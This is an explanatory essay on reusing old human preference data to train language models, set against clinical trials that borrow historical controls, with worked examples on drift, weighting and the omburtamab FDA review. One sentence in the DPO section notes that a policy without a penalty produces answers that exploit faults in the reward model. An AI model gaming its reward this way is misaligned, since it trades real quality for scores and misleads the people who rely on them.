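# Reusing old human feedback to train AI models: lessons from clinical trials that borrow past data

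## What preference data are and what it means to borrow them

Preference data are records of which of two AI answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these records to train models to give answers people like better. Many of the records are years old, and either other people made the judgements or the answers came from models that nobody runs any more. Clinical trial statisticians face a similar problem when they decide how much weight to give past patients relative to newly recruited ones. They use the term "borrowing" for including data from outside the current study in its analysis, at full or reduced weight. The two fields developed separately and the link between them is largely an analogy, but the basic formula for discounting old data has the same form in both.

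### How comparisons become scores

Developers ask people to compare answers mainly because picking the better of two is easier than writing a good one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training with human feedback, describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which a judge conversed with a model and chose between two possible replies. The judge marked the choice on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so ties were impossible. Other interfaces offer five points and allow a tie. Before training, developers usually discard how strong each preference was and keep only which answer won. The winning answer may be incorrect, since the judge may have had to choose between two wrong ones.

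*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces a record from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements on the answers of many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The record consists of the question, the two answers and the user's choice, with no numerical score for either answer.

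To get from choices to scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same number to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so only the differences between scores have meaning.

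Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a headache. The cautious answer only tells him to ask a doctor or pharmacist. The direct answer explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood pressure tablets less effective, suggests paracetamol instead, and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. Suppose also that four years ago a developer showed this pair to 100 judges and 70 chose the cautious answer. The scores are fitted to make those choices as probable as possible, which puts the cautious answer ahead by the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85.

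A language model can write endlessly many answers, so no developer could fit a separate score to each. Instead the developer trains a reward model, which learns from preference data to score answers as the human judges would. The usual method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is to replace the final output layer of an existing language model with a component that produces a single number. Training then adjusts the whole network so that chosen answers score above rejected ones across all the records, as the Bradley-Terry formula requires. The reward model can then score answers that no person has seen. It can also use what it learned from the blood pressure question to score answers about antibiotics or sleeping pills, whether or not it applies there.

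The developer then uses these scores to train the language model. At this stage the model is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. Without that limit, the policy tends to produce answers that score well because of faults in the reward model. The number τ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty.

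*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO, which trains the language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The trick is algebraic. For any given reward, the policy that best balances score against penalty has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the probabilities:

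r(answer) = τ × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's score from the other's. The resulting formula gives the chance of each recorded choice in terms of the language model's probabilities, and the developer can train on it directly.

Meta used τ = 0.1 for its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At that value, if training doubles the probability of the cautious answer and halves that of the direct one, the formula implies that only about 53% of judges prefer the cautious answer. To match the recorded 70%, the odds of the cautious answer against the direct one would have to rise nearly 4,800-fold. Small changes to the probabilities of individual words and word fragments can add up to an increase that large,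 because the probability of a whole answer is the product of many such probabilities.

Reward modeling and DPO use the same records and make the same Bradley-Terry assumption. A reward model learns from old answers what people like in general, while DPO changes how likely the model being trained is to produce those exact answers.

### Why developers keep old comparisons

New judgements are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data supplier at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Buyers commonly throw out a good part of the first batches because the judges are still learning the task. Suppliers plan their workforce weeks ahead, so a team that finds a gap in its data late may have to wait. Most teams outside the large companies have no such budget, and many collect no human judgements of their own. For a small team, the realistic choice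 is often between reusing somebody else's old comparisons and having none. Lambert also says that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Volume matters most for rare prompts. In the preference data for Llama 3, general English conversation made up 82% of the comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and all languages other than English together 5%. Meta collected these data over six rounds of training. If a collection of 100,000 comparisons had the same shares, spread evenly over six rounds and over the seven non-English languages that Llama 3 supported, each of those languages would have about 740 comparisons, with about 120 from the latest round. A developer who kept only the latest round would still have over 13,000 comparisons in general English, but very little data on what Thai speakers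 want. Two or three of the 120 Thai comparisons might involve questions about medicines.

### Four ways in which old feedback can differ from what is needed now

The 70 out of 100 judges who chose the cautious answer four years ago may be a poor guide today for several reasons, each needing a different remedy.

The same people may have changed their minds, perhaps because they have since used chatbots every day, found them reliable on medicines and grown tired of being sent to the pharmacist. If the developer asked the same 100 people again and only 45 chose the cautious answer, the score difference would move from +0.85 to −0.20, and the direct answer would rank first. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists new information and social influence among the causes of such shifts. It also notes that standard training methods treat conflict between old and new records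 as random noise and give old and new judgements equal weight. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift even during labelling and depend on how the question is framed.

Even if nobody's preferences have changed, the judges may be different people from the ones the model is meant to serve. Such data are off-population. Suppose that 80% of people who live near a doctor prefer the cautious answer, against 40% of people who live a day's travel from one. A panel drawn three-quarters from the first group would produce the recorded 70%. If three-quarters of the new model's users live far from a doctor, the correct figure for them is 50%. The plain Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this difference because it assumes that all judges share one set of scores. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences can bias the reward model and leave the policy misaligned with the people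 it should serve. They also ask whether the target should be the average person, a particular group or each user separately. More data will not settle that question, and in this invented example the average may suit neither group.

The answers may come from an earlier model, which makes the records off-policy data. Suppose that four years ago the judges chose the cautious answer because the direct one got a drug interaction wrong. Their judgement still holds for those two answers. But the new model writes accurate direct answers, which nobody has judged. A reward model that generalises from the old record may learn that sending people to the pharmacist is good in itself, when the judges disliked the error. Lambert reports a working assumption among developers that the best comparisons use answers from the current family of models, because each model has its own typical phrasing and faults.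 He concedes that this need "is not well documented".

Finally, the labelling instructions may have changed. Judges who work for a developer follow a written guide, often many pages long. If the old guide told them to rank any answer that refers a patient to a professional above one that does not, the 70% figure reflects the guide at least as much as the judges' opinions. Under a new guide that rewards accurate information, the same people with the same opinions could give the same pair the opposite label. This happens in practice. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI write that safety data can go out of date as guidelines change, and that fixing this often requires relabelling the data or collecting new data. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* makes the same point about feedback the company had already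 collected.

Vague instructions also damage preference data, and their effects can overlap with those of the choice of judges. Mu and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment in which some judges who ranked replies to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would have been useless to people in other countries. Clearer instructions or judges from other countries might have prevented the mistake.

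A new count of 45 out of 100 would therefore show drift, meaning a difference between what old data show and what the same measurement would show today, but not its cause. To find the cause, the developer has to change one thing at a time. The first step is to give the old pair of answers back to the original judges with the original guide. Any difference then comes from judges changing their minds, or from the inconsistency of people who answer the same question differently on different days. Bringing in new judges, then new answers, then the new guide shows the effect of each. Few developers can run the whole sequence, because the judges were often contract workers who have moved on and the guide may be missing. Lambert notes that labs normally never release their labelling instructions, and that OpenAI published one well-known set in 2022 and later deleted it.

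### Control groups, present and past

A clinical trial has to separate the effect of a treatment from everything else that affects patients' outcomes. Some illnesses improve by themselves, some patients feel better because they expect to, and hopeful doctors see progress that is not there. A randomised trial addresses this by assigning patients at random to the new treatment or to a control group, which receives a placebo or an existing treatment. This tends to make the two groups alike, even in ways that nobody thought to measure, so a large enough difference in outcome suggests that the treatment caused it. A control group recruited over the same period as the treated patients is called a concurrent control.

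An external control, by contrast, is a comparison group from outside the trial. It is called a historical control if its patients are from an earlier time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has accepted external controls in suitable cases for decades. But its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), warns that in many situations such a comparison is unlikely to give credible proof that a drug works.

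Trialists borrow past controls mostly because they cannot find enough new ones. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also a draft, gives small patient populations and ethical objections as reasons, and notes that most proposals concern children and rare diseases. Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating and Reporting Frequentist Operating Characteristics of Clinical Trials*, add precision medicine, where a treatment suits only patients with a particular biological marker, so each trial is small. Trialists also borrow for patients' sake, because each past control they can use means one fewer sick person they must assign to a placebo.

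Borrowed patients can replace the concurrent control group or add to it. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues work through a trial that adds 10 external controls to 15 concurrent ones, with 15 treated patients. Keeping some concurrent controls increases the sample size and also lets the trialist check whether the borrowed patients resemble them.

Past patients are often not comparable to new ones, even when they have the same disease. The FDA gives the example of inherited disorders that doctors once diagnosed from symptoms and now detect earlier with a genetic test. Suppose that patients with such a disorder die at 50 on average, with or without a new drug. If doctors used to diagnose it at 45 and now diagnose it at 40, the past patients lived five years after diagnosis and the new ones live ten, so the drug appears to double survival even though it has no effect.

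To judge whether outside data are relevant, the FDA asks how similar the populations are, whether the outcome was measured differently, how recent the data are and whether medical care has changed since. For preference data, the first two questions become who the judges were and what guide they followed. The other two carry over less well. A preference is an opinion that its owner can revise, unlike a past patient's date of death. The closest medical equivalent to answers from an earlier model is a change in the care that accompanies a treatment. Trials also usually borrow data to estimate only one or two quantities, such as the survival rate without the drug, whereas a reward model uses borrowed data to score answers to every prompt a user might type.

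### The weighted likelihood

Both fields fit their models by maximum likelihood or by something built on it. The likelihood of a candidate value is the probability that the observed data would have had if that value were the true one. The value might be a survival rate or the scores in a reward model. Taking logarithms turns a product over independent records into a sum, and an analyst can then give some records less weight than others:

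total log-likelihood = log-likelihood of new data + a × log-likelihood of old data, with a between 0 and 1

The analyst ignores the old data when the weight a is 0, and pools the old and new data when it is 1, counting every record equally. At a = 0.5, the ten external controls in the trial described by Kopp-Schneider and colleagues would count as five.

In clinical trials this form is called a power prior, because multiplying a log-likelihood by a is the same as raising the likelihood to the power a. *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025) credits it to the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen, who published it in 2000. In AI training, a multiplies each old comparison's contribution to the reward model or to DPO. The weight can vary between records. Son and colleagues reduce it as a record ages, and importance weights adjust it according to how likely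 the new model is to write the old answer.

In the invented comparison, the developer still has the 100 old judgements, 70 of them for the cautious answer, and can now afford 40 new ones. Of the new judges, 18 (45%) choose the cautious answer. For yes-or-no data like these, using the weighted likelihood means counting each new judgement with weight 1 and each old one with weight a. The estimated share choosing the cautious answer is therefore (18 + 70a) / (40 + 100a). *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) derives the same result for the power prior when the analyst starts with next to no prior opinion.

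| Weight a | The 100 old judgements count as | Estimated share for the cautious answer | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 7.9 points |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50% | 6.4 points |
| 0.5 | 50 | 59% | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | 63% | 4.0 points |

Raising a lowers the variance, which is how much the estimate would change if the developer repeated the exercise with other judges. With only forty people, three or four unusual ones can move the result by several points. Giving the old judgements more weight reduces the influence of any small group.

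The old judgements also bias the estimate towards whatever was true when people made them, and the bias grows with a. If the true share today is 45%, any weight above 0.1 puts the cautious answer ahead, even though most current judges prefer the direct one. More old data of the same kind would make this worse. The usual measure of uncertainty would not reveal the problem, because it shrinks as a grows whether or not the old data still apply.

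If 26 of the 40 new judges (65%) had chosen the cautious answer, the case for pooling would look much stronger, because a five-point gap from the old figure is well within what chance produces in a sample of 40. Giving the old data full weight would then cut the typical error from about 7.5 points to about 4, and any bias it introduced would probably be small. The right weight therefore depends on the size of the drift, which the developer can estimate only from the new data, and only roughly because the sample is small.

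Developers already make this choice, though seldom in these terms. In each of Llama 3's six rounds, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data it had so far, except pairs that judges had rated nearly equal, and ran DPO on only the latest batches. In the notation of trial statistics, the same old comparisons had a weight of 1 in reward-model training and 0 in DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* justifies the second choice by the answers being compared, not by the judges. The best models of the previous rounds had written the answers in the recent batches, so the text was closer to what the model in training would write.

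## Past patients and randomised controls compared

Medical researchers have tested many treatments against both past patients and randomised controls, so they can measure how far past data have drifted. If the two methods give different results for the same treatment, the choice of controls is a likely reason.

### The same treatments, tested both ways

In *Randomized versus Historical Controls for Clinical Trials* (1982), Sacks, Chalmers and Smith examined six therapies that researchers had studied with both historical and randomised controls, among them anticoagulant drugs after a heart attack. Of the 56 trials with historical controls, 44 (79%) found the therapy better than the control treatment, compared with only 10 of the 50 randomised trials (20%).

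Treated patients fared about equally well in both kinds of trial, but past controls generally did worse than randomised ones. This made the therapy look better in trials that used past controls. Adjusting for known differences in prognosis, where the published reports allowed it, barely changed the results.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem, since a small trial can miss a real benefit, and Sacks and colleagues accepted that some of the randomised trials may have done so. Gore (1981) reports in *Assessing Clinical Trials* that the non-randomised studies of anticoagulants from the 1950s and 1960s, taken together, suggested that the drugs prevented 53% of deaths after a heart attack. In later randomised trials, the figure was 20%. The drugs did help, but well over half of the apparent benefit came from how researchers had chosen the controls.

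Diehl and Perry (1986), in *A comparison of randomized concurrent control groups with matched historical control groups*, matched randomised control groups in cancer trials with historical control groups that had the same disease, stage and length of follow-up. Of the 43 matched pairs, 42% differed in survival or relapse-free survival by more than 10 percentage points, 21% by more than 20 and 5% by more than 30.

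Some gaps of this size are due to chance. If two groups of 50 patients each had a true survival rate of 50%, their observed survival rates would differ by more than 10 points about 27% of the time and by more than 20 points about 4% of the time. But chance does not explain why the randomised controls did better in 17 of the 18 pairs that differed by more than 10 points. If each group were equally likely to do better, the randomised controls would do better in at least 17 of 18 pairs only about once in 14,000 times.

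The direction matters because many borrowing methods assume exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect one study's true value to be higher than another's. Exchangeable studies can differ, but their differences tend to cancel out over many studies. In Diehl and Perry's data, anyone who knew which group was historical could have guessed which one did worse. The assumption is still in use, and *Stratified Randomization Incorporating Historical Control Data* (2026) notes that designs which add past controls to randomised ones are valid only if the two are exchangeable.

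One reason for the gap is that doctors and researchers choose whom to treat and whom to compare them with. *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (1983) covers 145 papers on treatments for heart attacks. In 14% of the trials that concealed the random assignment from doctors, at least one characteristic that affects prognosis was unevenly spread between the groups. The figure was 27% where doctors might have known the assignment in advance, and 58% where researchers had picked the controls without randomising.

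### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

In the 1980s some cancer specialists began treating breast cancer with doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy a woman's bone marrow. They removed some of her marrow beforehand and returned it afterwards. They reasoned that if ordinary doses killed some of the cancer, much larger ones might kill all of it.

In *High-Dose Chemotherapy and Autologous Bone Marrow Support as Consolidation*, Peters, Ross and colleagues (1993) reported on women whose cancer had reached at least 10 lymph nodes under the arm. After a median follow-up of two and a half years, they estimated that 72% of the women were alive without a relapse. For similar patients they selected from three other chemotherapy trials, the figures were between 38% and 52%. The high-dose treatment killed 12% of the women who received it.

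The two sets of women differed in more than their treatment. To enter the transplant study, a woman needed clear scans of the head, chest, abdomen, pelvis and bones, clear marrow biopsies, and good heart and lung function. These tests kept out women whose cancer had spread unnoticed. Peters and colleagues enrolled 102 women but analysed 85. They left out 17, including two who relapsed during the initial standard chemotherapy and 11 eligible women who never had the transplant, six of them because an insurer refused to pay. Of the 10 untransplanted women they could follow, six relapsed. They called for a randomised trial, which had already begun.

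Hospitals adopted bone marrow transplants for breast cancer before any large randomised trial had reported. From 1991 breast cancer was the most common reason for a transplant, according to CancerNetwork's *Survey Builds Case for Transplants in Breast Ca*. By the end of the decade more than 20,000 American women had undergone the procedure, as a patient advocate recounts in *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*. Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation* describes private hospitals advertising cut-price offers. Confidence in the early comparisons delayed the randomised evidence that could correct them. Researchers had expected to enrol about 1,000 women in two randomised trials within three years, but it took seven, partly because women could get the transplant without joining a trial.

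The randomised trial that Peters led assigned 783 women to either the transplant or an intermediate dose of the same drugs without a transplant. After a median of 37 months, 68% of the transplant group and 64% of the control group were alive without a relapse, a difference that chance could easily produce. The transplant reduced relapses from 32% to 22%, but CancerNetwork also reports that 7.4% of the women who had it died from the treatment, which cancelled most of the gain.

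The early comparison was wrong mainly because of its controls. Both groups in the randomised trial did about 20% better than past patients, as CancerNetwork reported when the results came out. Selection was probably only part of the reason, since the intermediate dose was not a standard treatment and may also have helped. But *What can we learn from phase II adjuvant trials in melanoma?* gives the same explanation for the randomised studies of this treatment in general: women on conventional chemotherapy survived much better than the historical controls had. There had been a warning sign in 1997, when researchers applied the transplant programmes' entry criteria to women on conventional doses whose cancer had spread to other organs. The apparent advantage of the transplant shrank, according to Relias Media's *Benefits of High-Dose Chemotherapy in Women with Metastatic Breast Cancer*.

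Peters's trial was one of five whose results came out together in April 1999. California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER* reports that three found no significant difference, one found slower relapse without longer survival, and one found a large survival advantage. Werner Bezwoda ran the trial with the large advantage in South Africa, and his work on the treatment proved to be fraudulent. Oncology News International's *Bezwoda 1985 Breast Cancer Transplant Study Fraudulent* covers the retraction of an influential earlier report of his. *A Review of Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer* cites a later analysis of 15 randomised trials in women at high risk of relapse, which found a longer time without relapse but no gain in overall survival.

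### The defence of historical controls

The best-known defenders of historical controls, Edmund Gehan and Emil Freireich, argued in 1974 that carefully selected past patients could make an adequate control group. Their case was partly ethical, since a doctor who expects a new treatment to be better has reason to give it to everyone. They also argued on practical grounds that historical controls had helped doctors recognise many useful cancer drugs, and that a modest bias matters little when only a large effect would make the treatment worth having.

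The practical argument holds up well for some diseases. In *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues (2021) found 45 approvals outside cancer between 2000 and 2019 that relied on external controls, although in a third of these the control was the patients' own earlier condition. One approval was for Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants with spinal muscular atrophy. Without treatment, these children die or need permanent ventilation by the age of two. On the drug, 90% were alive without ventilation, against 25% of 23 past patients. A bias of 20 percentage points, about the size of the bias in the transplant case, would not explain this 65-point gap.

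A careful analysis of non-randomised data also gave the right answer about transplants. Donald Berry, a statistician at Duke University, compared women in a transplant registry with women on standard doses in four clinical trials. Both groups had metastatic disease. Duke Health reports that he found no benefit from transplants after adjusting for age, hormone receptor status and where the cancer had spread. Berry took this as evidence that researchers can compare two treatments without randomising.

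It is hard to know in advance when adjustment will be enough. *Testing Treatments* points out that no analysis can account for a relevant feature of the patients that nobody recorded. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy* (1978) similarly objects to Gehan and Freireich that matching past patients to new ones almost presupposes that doctors already know everything that affects the outcome, when they keep discovering new factors. Berry's result is persuasive largely because randomised trials agree with it. The defenders' argument is much weaker for a treatment that has a moderate effect and no randomised trial.

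### Pocock's six conditions

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed a compromise: accepting past controls only under six strict conditions. Jahanshahi and colleagues note that he wanted to add controls from an earlier trial to the randomised controls of a new one, not to replace them. *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (Harton, Segal and colleagues, 2021) quotes all six conditions.

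1. The past patients must have received a precisely defined standard treatment, the same one that the new controls receive. Treatments change even when their names do not. Transplants for breast cancer are an example: *Stage III and oestrogen receptor negativity are associated with poor prognosis* cites a survey in which deaths within 100 days fell from 22% in 1989 to 5% in 1995.

2. They must come from a recent clinical study with the same entry requirements. Gore explains that the study should be recent because diseases and responses to treatment change over time. It should be a clinical study because patients tend to do better inside trials than outside them.

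3. Both studies must evaluate the treatment in the same way. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, point out that tests become more sensitive and that a term such as "partial response" can change its meaning. Even deaths can be a problem. Harton and colleagues note that electronic health records may capture as few as 30% of them, which would make past patients appear to live longer than they did.

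4. Important patient characteristics must have a similar distribution in both groups. Otherwise a difference in age or severity can look like an effect of the treatment.

5. The same organisation must have run the earlier study, with largely the same investigators, because results can vary with who provides the care and how.

6. Nothing else should give reason to expect different results. This covers whatever the other conditions leave out. One example in *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* is stage migration: better scans find small tumours that doctors used to miss, so patients with a given stage of cancer are now less ill on average than patients with the same stage were in the past.

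Hatswell and colleagues write that historical data only occasionally meet the conditions exactly. They propose a set of questions about the differences between studies instead of a pass-or-fail test.

Historical controls can be biased even when they seem acceptable. Gore describes 19 pairs of consecutive trials, examined by Pocock, in which the same treatment was used in both trials. In four pairs, survival on that treatment differed at the 2% significance level, when chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair. A similar difference appeared between the fifth and sixth British trials in acute myeloid leukaemia. Gore advises abandoning the historical controls in such cases, and adds that failing to find a bias does not prove there is none.

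### Where a discount would have helped

Giving less weight to the past patients would not have corrected the estimate from the early transplant comparison, because there were no new patients on standard treatment to compare them with. If 45 of 100 past patients were alive without a relapse, counting each as a tenth of a patient would give 4.5 out of 10, which is still 45%. The typical error from chance would rise from 5 percentage points to about 16, so the transplant's 27-point lead would have looked inconclusive, which might have made hospitals more cautious.

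Discounting past patients reduces bias more when the trial has its own controls. Suppose 64% of 50 randomised controls and 68% of the transplant group are alive without a relapse. Adding the 100 past patients at full weight lowers the estimate for the controls to 51%, which raises the apparent benefit from 4 points to 17. At a weight of a tenth, the estimate is 61% and the apparent benefit is 7 points. Borrowing from more historical groups would not remove the remaining bias if they are all biased in the same direction, as Diehl and Perry's mostly were.

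A disagreement like the one between the leukaemia trials is visible in the results, and some methods reduce the weight of old data when they conflict with new data. Pan (2026), in *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, tested one of these methods in simulated trials with 50 treated patients, 25 randomised controls and up to 250 past ones. In one set of trials, 30% of patients responded with or without the treatment, but only 15% of the past controls had responded. With 250 past controls at full weight, 63% of the trials wrongly showed a benefit from the treatment. The method's down-weighting cut this type I error rate to 10%, four times the 2.5% target.

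Discounting is less suitable when the old records measured something else. Pan simulated past records that wrongly listed a fifth of non-responders as responders. Pooling then understated the treatment's effect by 12 points, and discounting understated it by about 5. In another simulation, the past response rate was 37% instead of 30%, because of real drift in one version and recording errors in the other. The discount was about the same in both, since it depended only on the results. An analyst who knew how the hospital had recorded responses would have excluded the faulty data.

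If the past patients are a different mix from the trial's, Pan recommends adjusting for the difference before discounting their data. In his example, 80% of the past patients belonged to the group with the better prognosis, against 50% of the trial's patients. Comparing patients within each group, then weighting the groups by their shares in the trial, reduced the bias from 1.9 points to 0.8 with 250 past controls, but did not reduce it with only 25. The same adjustment would have been hard in the transplant case, because if the earlier patients never had the scans, nobody can work out which of them would have passed.

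Pan's results concern patients, but his order of work (repair, exclude, then discount) makes sense for preference data too. In the blood pressure example, the old panel contained too many people who lived near a doctor. If the records show where each judge lived, the developer can reweight the two groups to match the new model's users. This moves the share for the cautious answer from 70% to 50% without discounting any of the old data. If the judges answered the wrong question because their labelling guide was outdated, giving their judgements half weight would only halve their influence.

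## Omburtamab: a drug judged against patients from earlier decades

Omburtamab is an antibody that carries radioactive iodine to tumour cells. The company Y-mAbs wanted to sell it for children whose neuroblastoma had come back in the brain or the membranes around it. Neuroblastoma is a cancer that usually starts in or near the adrenal glands. According to Y-mAbs' *Sponsor Briefing Document* (2022), only 9 to 18 American children a year have such a relapse.

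Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York began testing omburtamab in 2004. The trial had no control group because it was meant to find a safe dose in about 30 patients. By the end of 2018, the doctors had treated 94 children with neuroblastoma at the dose Y-mAbs later proposed, and 54% of them were alive three years after the relapse. In the briefing document for its advisers' meeting in October 2022, the FDA (2022) compared these children with 79 from a German registry, in records going back to 1990, and found that 15% of the German group were alive after three years.

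Y-mAbs based its case on a narrower comparison of children who had received radiotherapy and at least one other treatment after the relapse, 89 from the trial and 34 from the registry. It weighted them by propensity score, a child's estimated chance of belonging to the trial group given characteristics such as age at diagnosis. Registry children who resembled the trial's patients therefore counted for more. After weighting, three-year survival was 54% in the trial group and 31% in the registry group. The hazard ratio, which is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group, was 0.58 (95% interval 0.31 to 1.09), meaning a 42% lower death rate in the treated group.

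Y-mAbs argued that a randomised trial was neither feasible nor ethical, and the arithmetic supports its claim about feasibility. A trial with two equal groups would need about 106 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.58. At the survival rates the company reported, that would mean following about 180 children for three years. Recruiting them would take 10 to 20 years even if every eligible American child took part.

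### More treatment before the drug

Before giving omburtamab, the New York doctors recommended surgery where possible, then radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Of the 94 trial children, 76% had all three, compared with 21 of the 79 registry children (27%). Median survival was 9.9 months for the whole registry group but 29.8 months for those 21, and 38% of them were alive at three years. Comparing the trial children with only those 21 cuts the trial's lead in three-year survival from 39 percentage points to 16.

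The 38% may partly or wholly reflect which children received all three kinds of treatment, since they had to be fairly well and live long enough to do so. The children in the trial had met the same conditions, so the 15% benchmark was too low whether or not the extra treatment saved lives. It is unclear how much too low, because the 95% interval around the 38% runs from 18% to 58%.

The two groups also received different treatments. *131I-Omburtamab for neuroblastoma with central nervous system or leptomeningeal metastases* (Barone, 2022) reports that 95% of the trial children in the FDA's main analysis had radiotherapy to the whole brain and spine (craniospinal irradiation), compared with none of the registry children. Y-mAbs replied that nobody had shown this to work better than other radiotherapy, and that children who received it in the company's own trials had not lived longer. But by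 the FDA's figures, only about four of the 77 trial children in its analysis had gone without it, far too few to reveal a difference.

### Survival that improved over the years

All the children in the trial had relapsed in September 2005 or later, but 44 of the 79 children in the registry had relapsed earlier. Median survival was 9.6 months for the registry children who relapsed before that date and 15.7 months for those who relapsed after it. The FDA had encouraged Y-mAbs to go back to 1990. FDA staff explained at the meeting that they had wanted a larger control group and had not known whether outcomes had changed (FDA, 2022). The literature available in 2017 had suggested that outcomes had not improved over several decades.

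The FDA's analysis shows how much this kind of drift can matter. The agency repeated the company's comparison using only trial children on the proposed dose. With 77 trial children and 34 registry children, the hazard ratio was 0.62. Dropping the 17 registry children who had relapsed before September 2005 raised it to 0.91, so about three-quarters of the apparent benefit disappeared. In a weighted likelihood, this is the same as changing the weight of the older records from 1 to 0. Unlike in the early transplant comparison, discounting could reduce the bias here even without concurrent controls, because the borrowed data included recent patients.

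The evidence that survival had improved was weak. The 95% interval for median survival in the later group, 5.3 to 29.8 months, contains the earlier group's entire interval. Y-mAbs also disputed the cut-off date. The German children came from three successive national trials, and the company argued that care had changed substantially between the 1990 and 1997 protocols but little after that. When it dropped only the 1990 patients and compared children treated at their first recurrence, the hazard ratio was 0.48. The FDA kept only registry children from the 2004 protocol, did not restrict the comparison to first recurrences, and got 0.89.

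Y-mAbs had a good reason for that restriction. In its comparison, 91% of the registry children were at their first recurrence, against 58% of the trial children. Later recurrences have a worse prognosis, so this difference would have made the drug look less effective than it was. But the company did not combine the restriction with a 2005 cut-off, so its result does not show how much of the remaining benefit came from using older controls.

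### Treatment in different countries

Every treated child in the comparison received the drug in New York and every control lived in Germany, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of omburtamab from the effect of being treated in New York. The FDA could not measure differences in supportive care between the countries. It also noted that the children in the trial had been well enough to travel and to have surgery to place the device that delivers the drug. The New York team had not systematically recorded what treatment the children received afterwards.

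Y-mAbs pointed to its second trial, which enrolled 50 children at eight hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. One year after the relapse, 92% were alive, almost the same share as in New York. This makes it less likely that one hospital's skill explained the results. But the second trial also lacked a control group, and its protocol called for the same intensive treatment before the drug.

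### Immortal time bias

Immortal time bias arises when the survival time counted for one group includes a period in which nobody in that group could have died. Y-mAbs counted survival in both groups from the day a child began the last kind of treatment given after the relapse. Children in the trial waited a median of 3.1 months after that day for their first dose of omburtamab. A child who died during the wait never entered the trial, so every child in it had survived that period.

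The registry children had no such guarantee, and 24 of the 79 (30%) died within 3.1 months of the same starting point. Three-year survival was 15%, or about 12 of the 79. If German doctors had given a useless drug to the 55 children who survived the first 3.1 months, the same 12 would have made up 22% of the treated group, and the drug would have appeared to raise survival by seven percentage points.

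The FDA corrected for this by counting the trial children's time from their first dose, which moved the hazard ratio from 0.91 to 1.02. As a check, it instead excluded the registry children who had died within 3.1 months, which gave 1.03. The correction was small because only two of the 17 remaining registry children had died that early. Requiring at least two kinds of treatment had probably already removed most of the other children who died early.

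Preference data can have the same fault. Suppose a developer compares new ratings from people who have used a chatbot for three months with old ratings from everyone who tried it. If dissatisfied people leave in the first few weeks, the new ratings will be higher even if the answers are no better.

### What a hazard ratio of 1.02 can show

The FDA made its corrections one after another:

| Registry children included | Trial / registry children | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
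|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy and at least one other treatment, all years | 77 / 34 | 0.62 | 0.32 to 1.20 |
| The same, but relapse in September 2005 or later | 77 / 17 | 0.91 | 0.41 to 2.02 |
| The same, with the trial clock starting at the first dose | 77 / 17 | 1.02 | 0.48 to 2.16 |

The last interval is compatible with a drug that halves the death rate and with one that doubles it. It includes the company's estimate of 0.58, so the FDA's result did not show that omburtamab was ineffective. Median survival in the same analysis was longer in the trial (31.3 months) than in the registry (24.4 months), but with only 17 controls, a few more or fewer deaths could have moved the registry figure by many months.

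The analysis does show that the apparent benefit depended on which controls the analyst chose. The interval also accounts only for chance. It would be just as wide whether craniospinal irradiation, which the FDA could not adjust for, produced all of the remaining difference or none of it.

Y-mAbs stressed that its six planned checks gave hazard ratios between 0.49 and 0.66, all in the drug's favour. Several changed the starting date or the required treatments, but they shared many older controls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. FDA staff told the committee that all analyses on both sides were post hoc, and that the results varied greatly with the method.

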